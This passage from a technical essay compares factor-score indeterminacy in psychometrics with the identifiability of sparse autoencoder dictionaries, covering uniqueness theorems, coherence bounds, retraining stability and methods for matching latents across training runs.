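Louis Guttman published this index in 1955. It is the lowest correlation that two equally admissible versions of the same factor can have. At ρ² = 0.5 the index is zero, so even a factor that correlates 0.71 with its best prediction has versions that are uncorrelated with each other.

For one factor with the same loading λ on each of p tests (λ is a loading here, not the penalty weight of an SAE), the general formula in Peeters reduces to

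ρ² = pλ² / (pλ² + 1 − λ²)

With λ = 0.6 this gives:

| Tests | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With five tests, u has a standard deviation of about 0.51. Someone whose predicted value is 0.3 could easily have 0.8 in one version of the factor and −0.2 in another, and so be above average in one and below average in the other. The versions can also differ in how the factor is distributed across the whole population. Johnson constructs two versions that have the same loadings and reproduce every test score, one with a bell-shaped u and one with a strongly skewed u. If the factor is an ability, only the skewed version implies a small group of exceptionally able people with no matching group at the bottom.

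Stanley Mulaik replied in 1976 that Guttman's index describes the worst case. If the arbitrary parts of two versions are unrelated, the versions correlate at ρ², which is also the average over all pairs. For five tests the average is 0.74, while the minimum is 0.48. The relevant number depends on the claim. For the claim that any admissible version would rank people in much the same way, it is the minimum. Similarly, an edit that is supposed to agree across all equally good dictionaries has to agree for the worst pair.

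David Bartholomew raised a more basic objection in the 1980s. He saw the phenomenon as ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved variable, which an analyst should report as a probability distribution around f̂. Peeters agrees that analysts should report this uncertainty but denies that doing so solves the problem, because f̂, the centre of the distribution, still lacks the properties that the factor has in the model. The two sides use the same formulas and numbers but disagree about whether there is one factor with unknown values or a family of variables that equally qualify as the factor. Test scores can't settle that disagreement.

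Wilson tried to explain the problem of non-unique factors to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow him. Papers on the problem appeared through the early 1930s, then received little attention as factor analysis with several factors became popular. Peter Schönemann and others revived the subject in the 1970s, and many of the old arguments returned. Steiger, who took part in the revival, remarks in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* that factor analysis had meanwhile become more firmly entrenched than ever. The method was useful for summarising data, and most users could do that without asking which version of a factor they had.

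### More tests, and what they cost

The British mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that the arbitrary part of g vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity. Testing more people doesn't help, because the indeterminacy remains even when the analyst knows the population's covariances exactly.

Peeters proves a much more general version for several factors, which may be correlated. As the number of tests p grows, the number of factors must stay finite, each factor must affect a fixed share of the tests, and the nonzero loadings, measured relative to the noise, must not shrink towards zero. Then ρ² goes to 1 for every factor and all admissible versions converge on f̂. Individual loadings may be weak as long as there are enough of them, and neither the factors nor the noise need to be normally distributed.

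This is in tension with simple structure, because a penalty that forces loadings to zero during estimation takes tests away from a factor. In the example above, a factor that loads on 20 tests has a ρ² of 0.92. If a penalty removed 15 of those loadings, the factor in the fitted model would have a ρ² of 0.74. Peeters therefore prefers to estimate all the loadings first and then rotate them towards simple structure, which makes the table easier to read without discarding information about the factors.

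Adding tests can also change which ability a factor represents. Johnson imagines a psychologist who starts with four tests that all involve rotating objects in the mind, then adds a fifth about finding one's way around a town. The new factor is based on more tests, but it may now represent spatial reasoning in general. There might be no fact about whether that is still the same ability.

### Thomson's bonds

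Everything so far has assumed that a factor model is true. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that Spearman's correlations could arise without a general factor. He supposed that the mind has very many small independent elements, later called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

It is easy to make this match the earlier example. Let there be 1,000 independent bonds with equal variance, and let each test be the sum of a random 360 of them. Two tests then share about 130 bonds, and their correlation is about 130/360 = 0.36. A single factor with a loading of 0.6 on every test gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 as well. The correlations agree, but the two models differ in what would happen if someone could change what lies behind the scores:

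| What someone raises, enough to lift test 1 by one point | Effect on each other test |
|---|---|
| The general factor, if there is one | 1 |
| The part unique to test 1, in the one-factor model | 0 |
| Every bond that test 1 uses | about 0.36 |
| All 1,000 bonds equally | 1 |

In the bonds model, "raise general ability" has no single meaning, for the same reason as in the cholesterol example, but with a thousand components instead of two. Lifting all the bonds equally would look just like lifting g, but lifting half of them twice as much would raise the total by the same amount and help some tests more than others.

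An experiment alone might not separate the models either. Suppose coaching for test 1 raises the score on that test by one point and the score on every other test by 0.36. This result fits the bonds model, but it also fits the one-factor model if the coaching raised g by 0.6 and the part unique to test 1 by 0.64. To tell the two models apart, the experimenter would already have to know what the coaching changed, which the experiment was meant to find out.

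Thomson's alternative goes further than Wilson's. Johnson notes that two versions of one factor agree on the number of latent variables, on every loading and on every correlation, while the bonds model changes all of these. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts the dispute that followed, in which Thomson doubted that g was more than a mathematical artefact and Spearman found the bonds contrived. Spearman may well have been right, but Thomson's argument holds even if bonds don't exist, because the correlations would look the same if they did. The correlations alone therefore can't support a claim about what raising g would do.

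### Realists and instrumentalists

On a realist reading, a factor is a cause that exists whether or not anyone measures it. Johnson gives the best argument for taking this reading seriously. The factor model embodies Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated events which don't cause each other should have a common cause that accounts for the correlation. The prediction f̂ fits the test scores better than f does, because u adds only noise, but f̂ can't be the common cause. Using f therefore gives a somewhat worse fit but explains the correlation. Discarding u as a fiction means denying something the model implies about the world, and that denial could be false.

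An instrumentalist treats factors as coordinates. Thurstone compared them to forces in physics, where one can describe an acceleration by a single force or by three forces along chosen axes, and it is pointless to ask how many forces there really are. On this view, rotation is harmless and f̂ is enough, as long as the aim is to summarise or predict.

Peeters takes a position in between, which he calls pragmatist-realist. He holds that one may believe in a factor if the factor model describes well how the data arose and the factor scores are close to determinate, even if nobody can name the factor. He also warns that naming a factor neither explains it nor shows that it exists.

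A claim about an intervention is hard to reconcile with pure instrumentalism. Saying that raising a factor would raise test scores implies that the factor exists, and neither a good fit nor a convenient set of axes is evidence that it does.

### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

The SAE decomposition x = b + Dz + e has the same form as the factor model, with the dictionary D as the loadings and the code z as the factors. If the autoencoder is linear, the rotation argument carries over directly. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* that two linear autoencoders whose decoders differ by an orthogonal matrix Q reconstruct every activation identically. A linear probe on the whole code does equally well on both, but a probe on only one or two latents may not, because a rotation can spread what was in one latent over many.

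They found this pattern in real SAEs. They trained the small language model Pythia-160M for five generations, each on text generated by the previous one, and fine-tuned the original SAE on each new model. Fine-tuning largely restored reconstruction. Probes on the full code also recovered, but probes on the top few latents stayed worse than in a control trained on real text. Results in Gemma-2-2B varied between layers. The experiment is consistent with fine-tuning recovering a subspace but not its old axes, though it doesn't show that a rotation was the cause.

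An actual SAE isn't linear, and its sparsity can rule out most rotations, just as sparsity favoured dictionary A over its rotated version B when inputs used only one of A's directions. Thurstone also used sparsity to choose among rotations, but he wanted zeros in the loadings, so that each test depends on few factors. An SAE has its zeros in the code, so each activation uses few latents, but each latent usually writes to nearly every dimension.

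The results on sparse loadings therefore don't apply to SAEs as they stand. They come closer to applying if variables and observations swap roles. Tokens then correspond to tests, and a token with a single active latent corresponds to a pure test, so the requirement of enough pure tests becomes a requirement that each latent sometimes fires alone. But Cui and colleagues assume that both tables have linearly independent columns, which is impossible when a dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions. Theorems for that case, including the one by Nelson and colleagues, need their own assumptions.

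Factor score indeterminacy does not literally apply to SAEs. *Factor Analysis* (2004), an encyclopedia entry, calls factors determinate if they can be computed as linear functions of the observed variables, as in principal component analysis. An SAE's encoder is not linear, but it also computes the code from the activation. Once the SAE is fixed, there is no u, and the activation determines each latent's value on a given token.

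A related problem comes back if the latent is supposed to measure something else, such as whether the model represents deception. The latent's activation is then an estimate of that feature, like f̂. The two may correlate at 0.9 or at 0.5, and an engineer can't tell which from the SAE's reconstruction error. The engineer is still better off than Spearman, who could never observe the mind's variables. Every activation in the model can be observed, so a feature that is a function of those activations is in principle fully observable.

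Wilson's counting argument also has a counterpart for SAEs, because an SAE with 16,000 latents on 2,000-dimensional activations has eight unknowns for every equation. High-dimensional activations don't help here as large test batteries do in Peeters's theorem, because the theorem requires fewer factors than half the number of variables, and this SAE has more latents than dimensions. Only sparsity could make the SAE's code unique.

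## When sparsity makes a dictionary and its codes unique

Sparsity can make a code unique because different combinations of a few directions rarely add up to the same vector. Suppose two codes z and z′ are k-sparse (each has at most k active latents) and give the same reconstruction with dictionary D. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k directions in D is linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), this is possible only when z = z′.

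The earlier example in a plane fails this test if we combine A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ into one dictionary. Any two of these vectors are linearly independent but no three are, so codes with one active latent are unique and codes with two are not. For example, the activation (3, 1) has one code that uses A₁ and A₂ and another that uses B₁ and B₂.

### Coherence and the classical guarantee

Nobody can check every set of 2k directions in a large dictionary, so the classical theory looks at pairs. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. Suppose Dv = 0 for some v with s nonzero entries, and let vⱼ be the largest of them in size. Taking the dot product of Dv with dⱼ gives

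vⱼ = −Σᵢ vᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other s − 1 entries. Each term has size at most μ|vⱼ|, so (s − 1)μ must be at least 1. Two different k-sparse codes for one activation would give such a v with s ≤ 2k, which is impossible if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Signal processing relies on both results. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states the result about independent sets. *Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*, a paper on finding where a signal comes from, uses the result about coherence.

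A large dictionary can't have very low coherence, because the space has no room to keep so many directions far apart. The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives the limit, known as the Welch bound. For m directions in n dimensions it is

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most k = 14. SAEs of this size often use k = 32 to 64. More dimensions raise this limit, but not enough for the SAEs that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Those SAEs had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and the guarantee could cover at most k = 31 for activations with 3,072 dimensions and k = 37 for those with 4,096. Real dictionaries also have much higher coherence than the Welch bound requires. If just two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the guarantee covers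 only k = 1.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so codes can still be unique when it fails. If the 16,384 directions were drawn at random, any 768 of them would be linearly independent with probability one, and codes with up to 384 active latents would be unique. The coherence bound is much lower because it treats every pair as if it were as close as the closest pair. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the same criticism and recommends the Babel function, which adds up the absolute cosines between one direction and a group of others. The Babel function equals coherence for a group of one, as the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes.

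### Codes that are nearly tied

Exact uniqueness is of limited use for an SAE because it reconstructs activations only approximately. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are linearly independent, but moving one unit of activation from one latent to the other changes the reconstruction by only √(2 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45. If the reconstruction error is that large, the two codes are about equally good. The encoder's choice between them doesn't affect steering with either latent, but it changes the amount that ablating a latent removes by one unit.

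The restricted isometry property excludes such near-ties. A dictionary has it at level δ < 1 if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. If z and z′ are k-sparse and both reconstruct x to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

Small errors then allow only small differences between codes. Low coherence implies this property, but checking it directly is as hopeless as checking independence.

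For a code to be unique, even latents that never fire together need distinct directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) studies SAEs that choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. Their dictionaries can contain closely aligned directions, as long as those latents do not fire on the same input. This condition prevents interference within a code, but it doesn't make the code unique, because another encoder could swap two almost identical latents.

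High coherence can also disrupt training. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. All methods worked well when the directions were independent. When the directions shared a strong common component, standard SAEs became severely unstable, and even the paper's proposed method left about 41% of latents dead.

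Coherence matters for editing even when the codes are unique. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, consider a network that reads each latent by a dot product with its direction. Steering latent j by α then changes the reading of latent i by α(dᵢ·dⱼ), and their bound on the output error grows with the sum of the squared cosines between dⱼ and the other directions. For m directions in n dimensions, this sum is on average at least m/n − 1, or about 20 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The side effects are small on any one latent, but together they are more than four times as large as the intended change. The error would be smaller in a network that ignores small readings.

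Miller and colleagues reduced the overlap by fine-tuning an SAE with a penalty on the cosines and then adapting the language model Gemma 2 2B to it. Replacing a latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" turned Mike into Aquaman in a word problem, and the model still got the arithmetic right. But this method makes edits cleaner by changing the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to edit the original model.

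### Recovering an unknown dictionary

Training an SAE has to find both the dictionary and the codes, and some ambiguity is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the order of the directions is arbitrary and that one can double a direction while halving its activation. This rescaling, like reversing the signs of both, leaves ablation unchanged but alters steering by a fixed α. Giving every direction length one rules out the rescaling. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) calls a dictionary and its codes essentially unique if only order and scale remain undetermined.

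In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer prove that the condition for a known dictionary, independence of every 2k directions, is also sufficient for uniqueness when the dictionary is unknown, if there are enough suitable samples. In general, their result requires a number of samples exponential in the size of the dictionary. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) gives an efficient method that needs only slightly more samples than a number proportional to the dictionary's size, but it assumes low coherence, among other things. Researchers often train SAEs on hundreds of millions of activations, so the amount of data is probably a smaller obstacle than the other assumptions.

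Peng and colleagues prove a broader uniqueness theorem. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most k features from a fixed dictionary, and that this dictionary satisfies the lower half of the isometry property. They also assume that, for every set of k features, the codes that use exactly that set do not fit into finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. Then any dictionary of the same size that meets the isometry condition and reproduces every activation exactly with k active latents has the same features and codes as the original, up to order. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2k active latents on some input.

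If the assumptions held, Peng and colleagues would have shown that the dictionary is a fact about the model, and ablation and steering would both be well defined. But an SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and the richness condition requires the data to contain every combination of active features. No dataset could do this, since there are about 10¹²⁰ ways to choose 40 features from 16,384.

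Their second theorem allows a dictionary that is too small and fits only approximately. It guarantees recovery of feature i, both its direction and when it fires, if

pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all features beyond the m most common)

Here pᵢ is how often the feature occurs, m is the number of latents, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The features must also vary enough in strength, and any two must sometimes occur apart. The guarantee is easier to get for common features, so an engineer editing a deception latent that fires on one token in a million may not have one.

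### When one concept contains another

Some concepts never occur apart from others. A text about jazz is always about music. Let a₁ be the direction for music and a₂ the direction for jazz, with activations z₁ and z₂. Peng and colleagues point out that for any λ ≥ 0,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The right-hand side describes a second dictionary with a different jazz direction. Because jazz texts are always music texts, the music latent fires on the same texts in both dictionaries, and so does the jazz latent. The two dictionaries also give the same sparsity and reconstruction.

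For example, if a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and λ = 1, the jazz direction in the second dictionary, scaled to length one, is (−1, 1)/√2. The activation (3, 2) then has codes 5 and 2√2 in that dictionary.

| Edit | Result in the first dictionary | Result in the second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate music | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Ablate jazz | (3, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Steer with music by 1 | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
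| Steer with jazz by 1 | (3, 3) | (2.29, 2.71) |

In the second dictionary, ablating jazz strengthens the music component and steering towards jazz weakens it. The engineer could not detect this from an input-side label, because the two jazz latents fire on the same texts and their activations are perfectly correlated. Accordingly, for nested features, the recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues guarantees only that we can recover when each feature fires.

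An L1 penalty would break this tie, since the total activation is 5 in the first dictionary and about 7.8 in the second. But the penalty would be lower still in a third dictionary with (1, 1)/√2 as its jazz direction, where the codes of (3, 2) are 1 and 2√2, or about 3.8 in total. So if the music activation is always large enough on jazz texts, minimizing the penalty produces a jazz latent that includes some music.

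*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty must meet, without assuming that the data come from true features. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another latent is active. Since jazz is a kind of music, separate latents for music and jazz would not be optimal. An L1 penalty can therefore reduce ambiguity by favouring a description that differs from the one the model uses.

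Dorrell found that real SAEs meet these conditions on their training dataset but increasingly fail to meet them on datasets less similar to it. An engineer who edits a model on unusual text may therefore be using latents that an SAE trained on such text would not have learned.

### One dictionary, two codes

A single SAE can contain both versions of a latent. Suppose its dictionary includes f₁, f₂ and a third direction proportional to f₂ − αf₁. Since

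f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + (f₂ − αf₁)

the same activation has one code that uses the first two latents and another that uses the first and third. Both reconstruct it equally well with two active latents. If the second and third latents have different labels, the activation also has two different explanations. This problem is sometimes called the incoherence of SAEs, a confusing name because it requires directions that overlap, which means high coherence.

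In one public Gemma 2 SAE with about 16,000 latents, three latents approximately satisfy this relation with α = 0.01. Going by their automatic labels, one code is entirely about symbols, and the other is partly about expressing inability. Because α is so small, the second and third directions must be almost the same, so this example mainly shows that near-duplicate latents can have very different labels.

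A trained SAE's encoder selects one of the two codes, but a different encoder for the same dictionary could return the other. This is how Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. A small version of their construction has four directions in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5, (1, 2)/√5

The activation (4, 5) can be encoded as (4, 5, 0, 0) or as (0, 0, √5, 2√5). Steering with the first latent adds the same vector whichever code the encoder returns. Ablating that latent subtracts 4 from the activation's first coordinate if the encoder returns the first code, but changes nothing if it returns the second.

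Their theorem states that for some dictionaries, every continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative that is equally sparse and at least as accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. Their proof uses an artificial dictionary whose directions all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so the theorem does not show that trained SAEs have this defect.

### A condition that can be measured

In symbols, the near-identifiability of Nelson and colleagues requires that for two independently trained SAEs, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′, some matrix Π that only reorders latents and flips signs gives

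‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

The definition concerns agreement between training runs, so two SAEs could satisfy it and both be wrong about the model. It also sets no upper limit on ε_z and ε_D, and any two SAEs satisfy it if these are large enough, so only small values are informative.

To make the isometry property measurable, they require it only for combinations of latents that the data produce. If S is the set of latents active on either of two random inputs, their approximate restricted isometry property requires the inequality above for all vectors that use only latents in S. It uses two inputs because the difference between two codes can involve the latents of both.

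They measure how far a set S departs from this ideal by adding up each latent's squared cosines with the others in S and averaging over the latents. This average can be low even if a few latents overlap heavily, so a low value doesn't establish the property. The average would be about 79/768 ≈ 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, and it is 0.183 for standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Adding the measure to the training loss lowers it to 0.114, not far from the value for random directions. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE trained this way an identifiable SAE (iSAE).

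Their main theorem states that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both meet these conditions:

- The approximate isometry property holds at some level δ < 1.
- Each latent is the only one shared by some pair of observed active sets, and any two latents sometimes occur apart.
- Among inputs with the same active set, the activations vary in all k directions.
- The data are bounded, and the reconstruction error is below a small limit on every input.
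- Each code gives the best reconstruction possible with its active latents.

The proof first matches groups of latents between the two SAEs. Inputs with the same k active latents lie close to a k-dimensional subspace. If these inputs vary enough, the other SAE must have a group of latents that spans almost the same subspace. Two groups that share exactly one latent span subspaces that intersect along that latent's direction. The matching subspaces of the other SAE must intersect in nearly the same line, which identifies the matching latent. Once the directions agree, the isometry property implies that the codes agree too.

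The differences in directions and codes shrink in proportion to the reconstruction error, so with a small enough error, ablation and steering would both be well defined, apart from the sign of a steering direction. But for k = 40 and activations of length one, the theorem limits the error to less than 1% of the activation's length, even if δ = 0. The SAEs on Pythia have mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179, so a typical error is about 40% of the activation's length. This is far above the limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that these SAEs would agree.

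With help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues later translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation exposed a gap in the original version, which assumed enough variation among inputs with the same active set in one SAE, while the proof requires it among inputs that share an active set in both SAEs. They fixed the gap with a stronger assumption. Lean has checked the explicit bounds, but not the argument that derives the required variation from the new assumption. The translation also showed that the bounds do not require the last condition in the list.

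### What happens on retraining

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 several times, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents of each pair of SAEs by direction, then compared which matched latents were active on the same input. Overlap is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

They tested four designs. AbsTopK keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and allows negative activations, so one latent can replace two that point in opposite directions. The iSAE adds the isometry penalty to AbsTopK. The most elaborate variant also replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its code in five steps.

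| Design | Cosine, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia | Cosine, synthetic | Overlap, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

On noiseless synthetic data generated from 4,096 random directions, the richest variant recovers almost the same dictionary and codes every time. On Pythia, it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs but the least stable dictionary and codes. The same happened on DINOv2, a vision model, where its overlap was 0.356. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee more agreement at the error levels that real SAEs reach.

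For standard TopK on Pythia, an overlap of 0.398 means that two SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active latents. When a latent is active in one SAE, its match in the other is inactive roughly four times in ten, and ablating the match then does nothing. Steering doesn't depend on the codes, but a cosine of 0.813 still corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between matched latents. That cosine is an average over all matched pairs, which can include near-copies and latents with no real counterpart.

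To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the disagreement, Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with a standard algorithm that adds one direction at a time. On synthetic data with AbsTopK, this raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good enough and the simple encoder caused the disagreement. On Pythia it lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. The trained encoders' agreement there evidently doesn't come from the dictionaries alone, perhaps because the same training procedure makes the encoders behave similarly. The isometry penalty raised the algorithm's overlap to 0.472 but lowered the encoders' overlap to 0.526.

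More stable latents were not clearly better for editing either. In one benchmark, zeroing latents is meant to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK scored 0.381, AbsTopK 0.330, the iSAE 0.348 and the richest variant 0.293. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may favour TopK, where zero clearly means a concept is absent. The benchmark scores each SAE separately, so it does not measure whether the same edit has the same effect after retraining.

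### Training that stops in the wrong place

Even if the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study this in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using data built from known features. Their simplest case has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which almost never occur together, and an SAE with two latents. Suppose the first latent fires on either feature and outputs (½, ½), while the second never fires. The squared error is then ½ for each feature. A perfect solution exists, but small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone do not reduce the error.

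Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. They prove that if an encoder can produce a given division of features among latents, and that division gives some latent two or more features, then such a minimum exists for it. The merged latent is a poor tool for editing because ablating it affects both features and steering with it adds both. If a run with another seed separates the features, editing the closest latent in that run has a different effect.

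Training may be able to escape such a point, because changing the encoder and decoder together may lower the loss. The proof also assumes extreme sparsity, with each of n features active on at most about one input in n, so its loss treats features as if they always occurred alone.

Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE with more latents than there are features can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any of the features. Low reconstruction loss alone is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Such a solution can use several latents for a feature that needs only one, so the result does not contradict the uniqueness theorems.

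In the main synthetic test, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and 16,000 latents, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features at a cosine above 0.95. A ReLU SAE recovered none, and its average best cosine was 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. About ten features were active on each input, which is well outside the sparsity the proof assumes, so the result does not show that spurious minima caused the failures.

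Restarting dead latents by pointing them at whatever the SAE reconstructs badly can let training escape a partial minimum. This lowered the final loss of an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. The result fits the theory, but it does not show that another training run would find the same directions as the restarted latents.

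## Testing whether a latent returns when the dictionary is retrained

Real SAEs don't meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, so an engineer has to retrain the SAE to find out whether a latent would return. Published results seem to conflict. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached an agreement of about 0.8 between dictionaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conflict comes partly from how each paper decides that two latents match and partly from differences between the SAEs.

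### How to run the test

Suppose the engineer wants to edit one latent of an existing SAE. The test has five steps:

1. Keep the model, layer, training text, dictionary size and other settings as they were, and change only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights.
2. Train several new SAEs, each with its own seed.
3. In each new dictionary, look for a counterpart of the latent, using a matching rule chosen beforehand.
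4. Work out how good a match chance alone would produce.
5. Report the result for that latent as well as the average for the dictionary.

A seed can set both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose kept the data order fixed, as did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Their results therefore isolate the effect of the initial weights, and dictionaries might differ more if the data order changed too.

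Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Matches between those SAEs may therefore partly result from their shared starting point.

The new SAEs also need enough training, and good reconstruction is weak evidence that they have had it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet even at 5 million tokens, reconstruction and the score on one targeted-ablation benchmark were already fairly close to those of the 500-million-token SAE. An SAE retrained on few tokens can therefore reconstruct well but lack a latent that a full-length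 rerun would contain.

### Five ways to measure a match

Let dᵢ be the directions in the original dictionary and d′ⱼ those in the retrained one, all of length one. The simplest measure is the maximum cosine,

cᵢ = maxⱼ (dᵢ·d′ⱼ)

which is the similarity between latent i and its nearest neighbour in the new dictionary. It is cheap and treats each latent separately. But several original latents can have the same nearest neighbour, so its average can be high even if the new dictionary has merged many latents into one.

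One-to-one matching prevents this by using each new latent only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine. It has to pair every latent with something, including latents that have no real counterpart, so the existence of a pair means nothing until one looks at its cosine. It can also separate a latent from its nearest neighbour. Take two original latents, A and B, and two new ones, P and Q, with these cosines:

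| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Latents A and B in the original dictionary both have their maximum cosine with P in the retrained one, at 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. One-to-one matching maximizes the total cosine, which is 1.0 if A is paired with P and B with Q, and 1.1 if A is paired with Q and B with P. It therefore pairs A with Q, at a cosine of 0.3, even though P is a near copy of A. For someone editing A, the maximum cosine is more useful.

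Such conflicts seem to be rare in practice. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of common latents with either method. Gerasimov and colleagues found an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two methods counted as matched. The methods differ more in the time and memory they need. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, one-to-one matching of 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory.

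The comparisons so far use only decoder directions, but the effect of ablating a latent also depends on when it fires. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the one-to-one matching twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder vectors. They call a latent shared if both runs give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. According to the EleutherAI post, they use this threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. The threshold is therefore a convenient way to separate good matches from bad ones in their data, and was not meant to limit how much two edits may differ.

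Without the threshold, agreement between the two matchings is weak evidence that a latent has returned. Ghosh and colleagues point out that both can select the same counterpart when its direction is only moderately similar. Even with the threshold, matched latents can fire on different inputs, because firing also depends on biases and, under TopK, on the other latents' scores.

Song and colleagues summarise a whole dictionary in one number, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with m latents each, it is

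PW-MCC = (1/m) × max over one-to-one pairings π of Σᵢ |dᵢ·d′_π(i)|

With more than two SAEs, PW-MCC is the average over all pairs of SAEs. It uses the absolute value of the cosine, so opposite directions count as a perfect match, although steering with them would push the model in opposite ways. PW-MCC also doesn't determine how many latents return. It is 0.8 if every matched pair of latents has a cosine of 0.8, in which case every latent passes the 0.7 threshold. It is also 0.8 if three-quarters of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.2, in which case a quarter of the latents have no counterpart.

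For a single latent, the most informative measure is the reappearance probability that Gerasimov and colleagues use. They train N more SAEs, count the number Xᵢ in which latent i has a maximum cosine of at least 0.7, and estimate

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

This shows how reliably a single latent returns across runs, but it needs many runs. It also ignores the encoder and treats a cosine of 0.71 the same as one of 0.99.

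### What chance alone would produce

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions. But among 16,384 random directions, the nearest neighbour of any given direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with it, so a mean maximum cosine must exceed 0.15 to be better than chance.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives the random baseline for mean maximum cosine from extreme-value statistics, and the formula agrees with simulations to within 0.03%. TopK SAEs trained on a small 128-dimensional transformer for modular arithmetic eventually reached a mean maximum cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline of about 0.30. With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the same 0.73 would be about five times the baseline, so multiples of the baseline are not comparable between models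 of different sizes.

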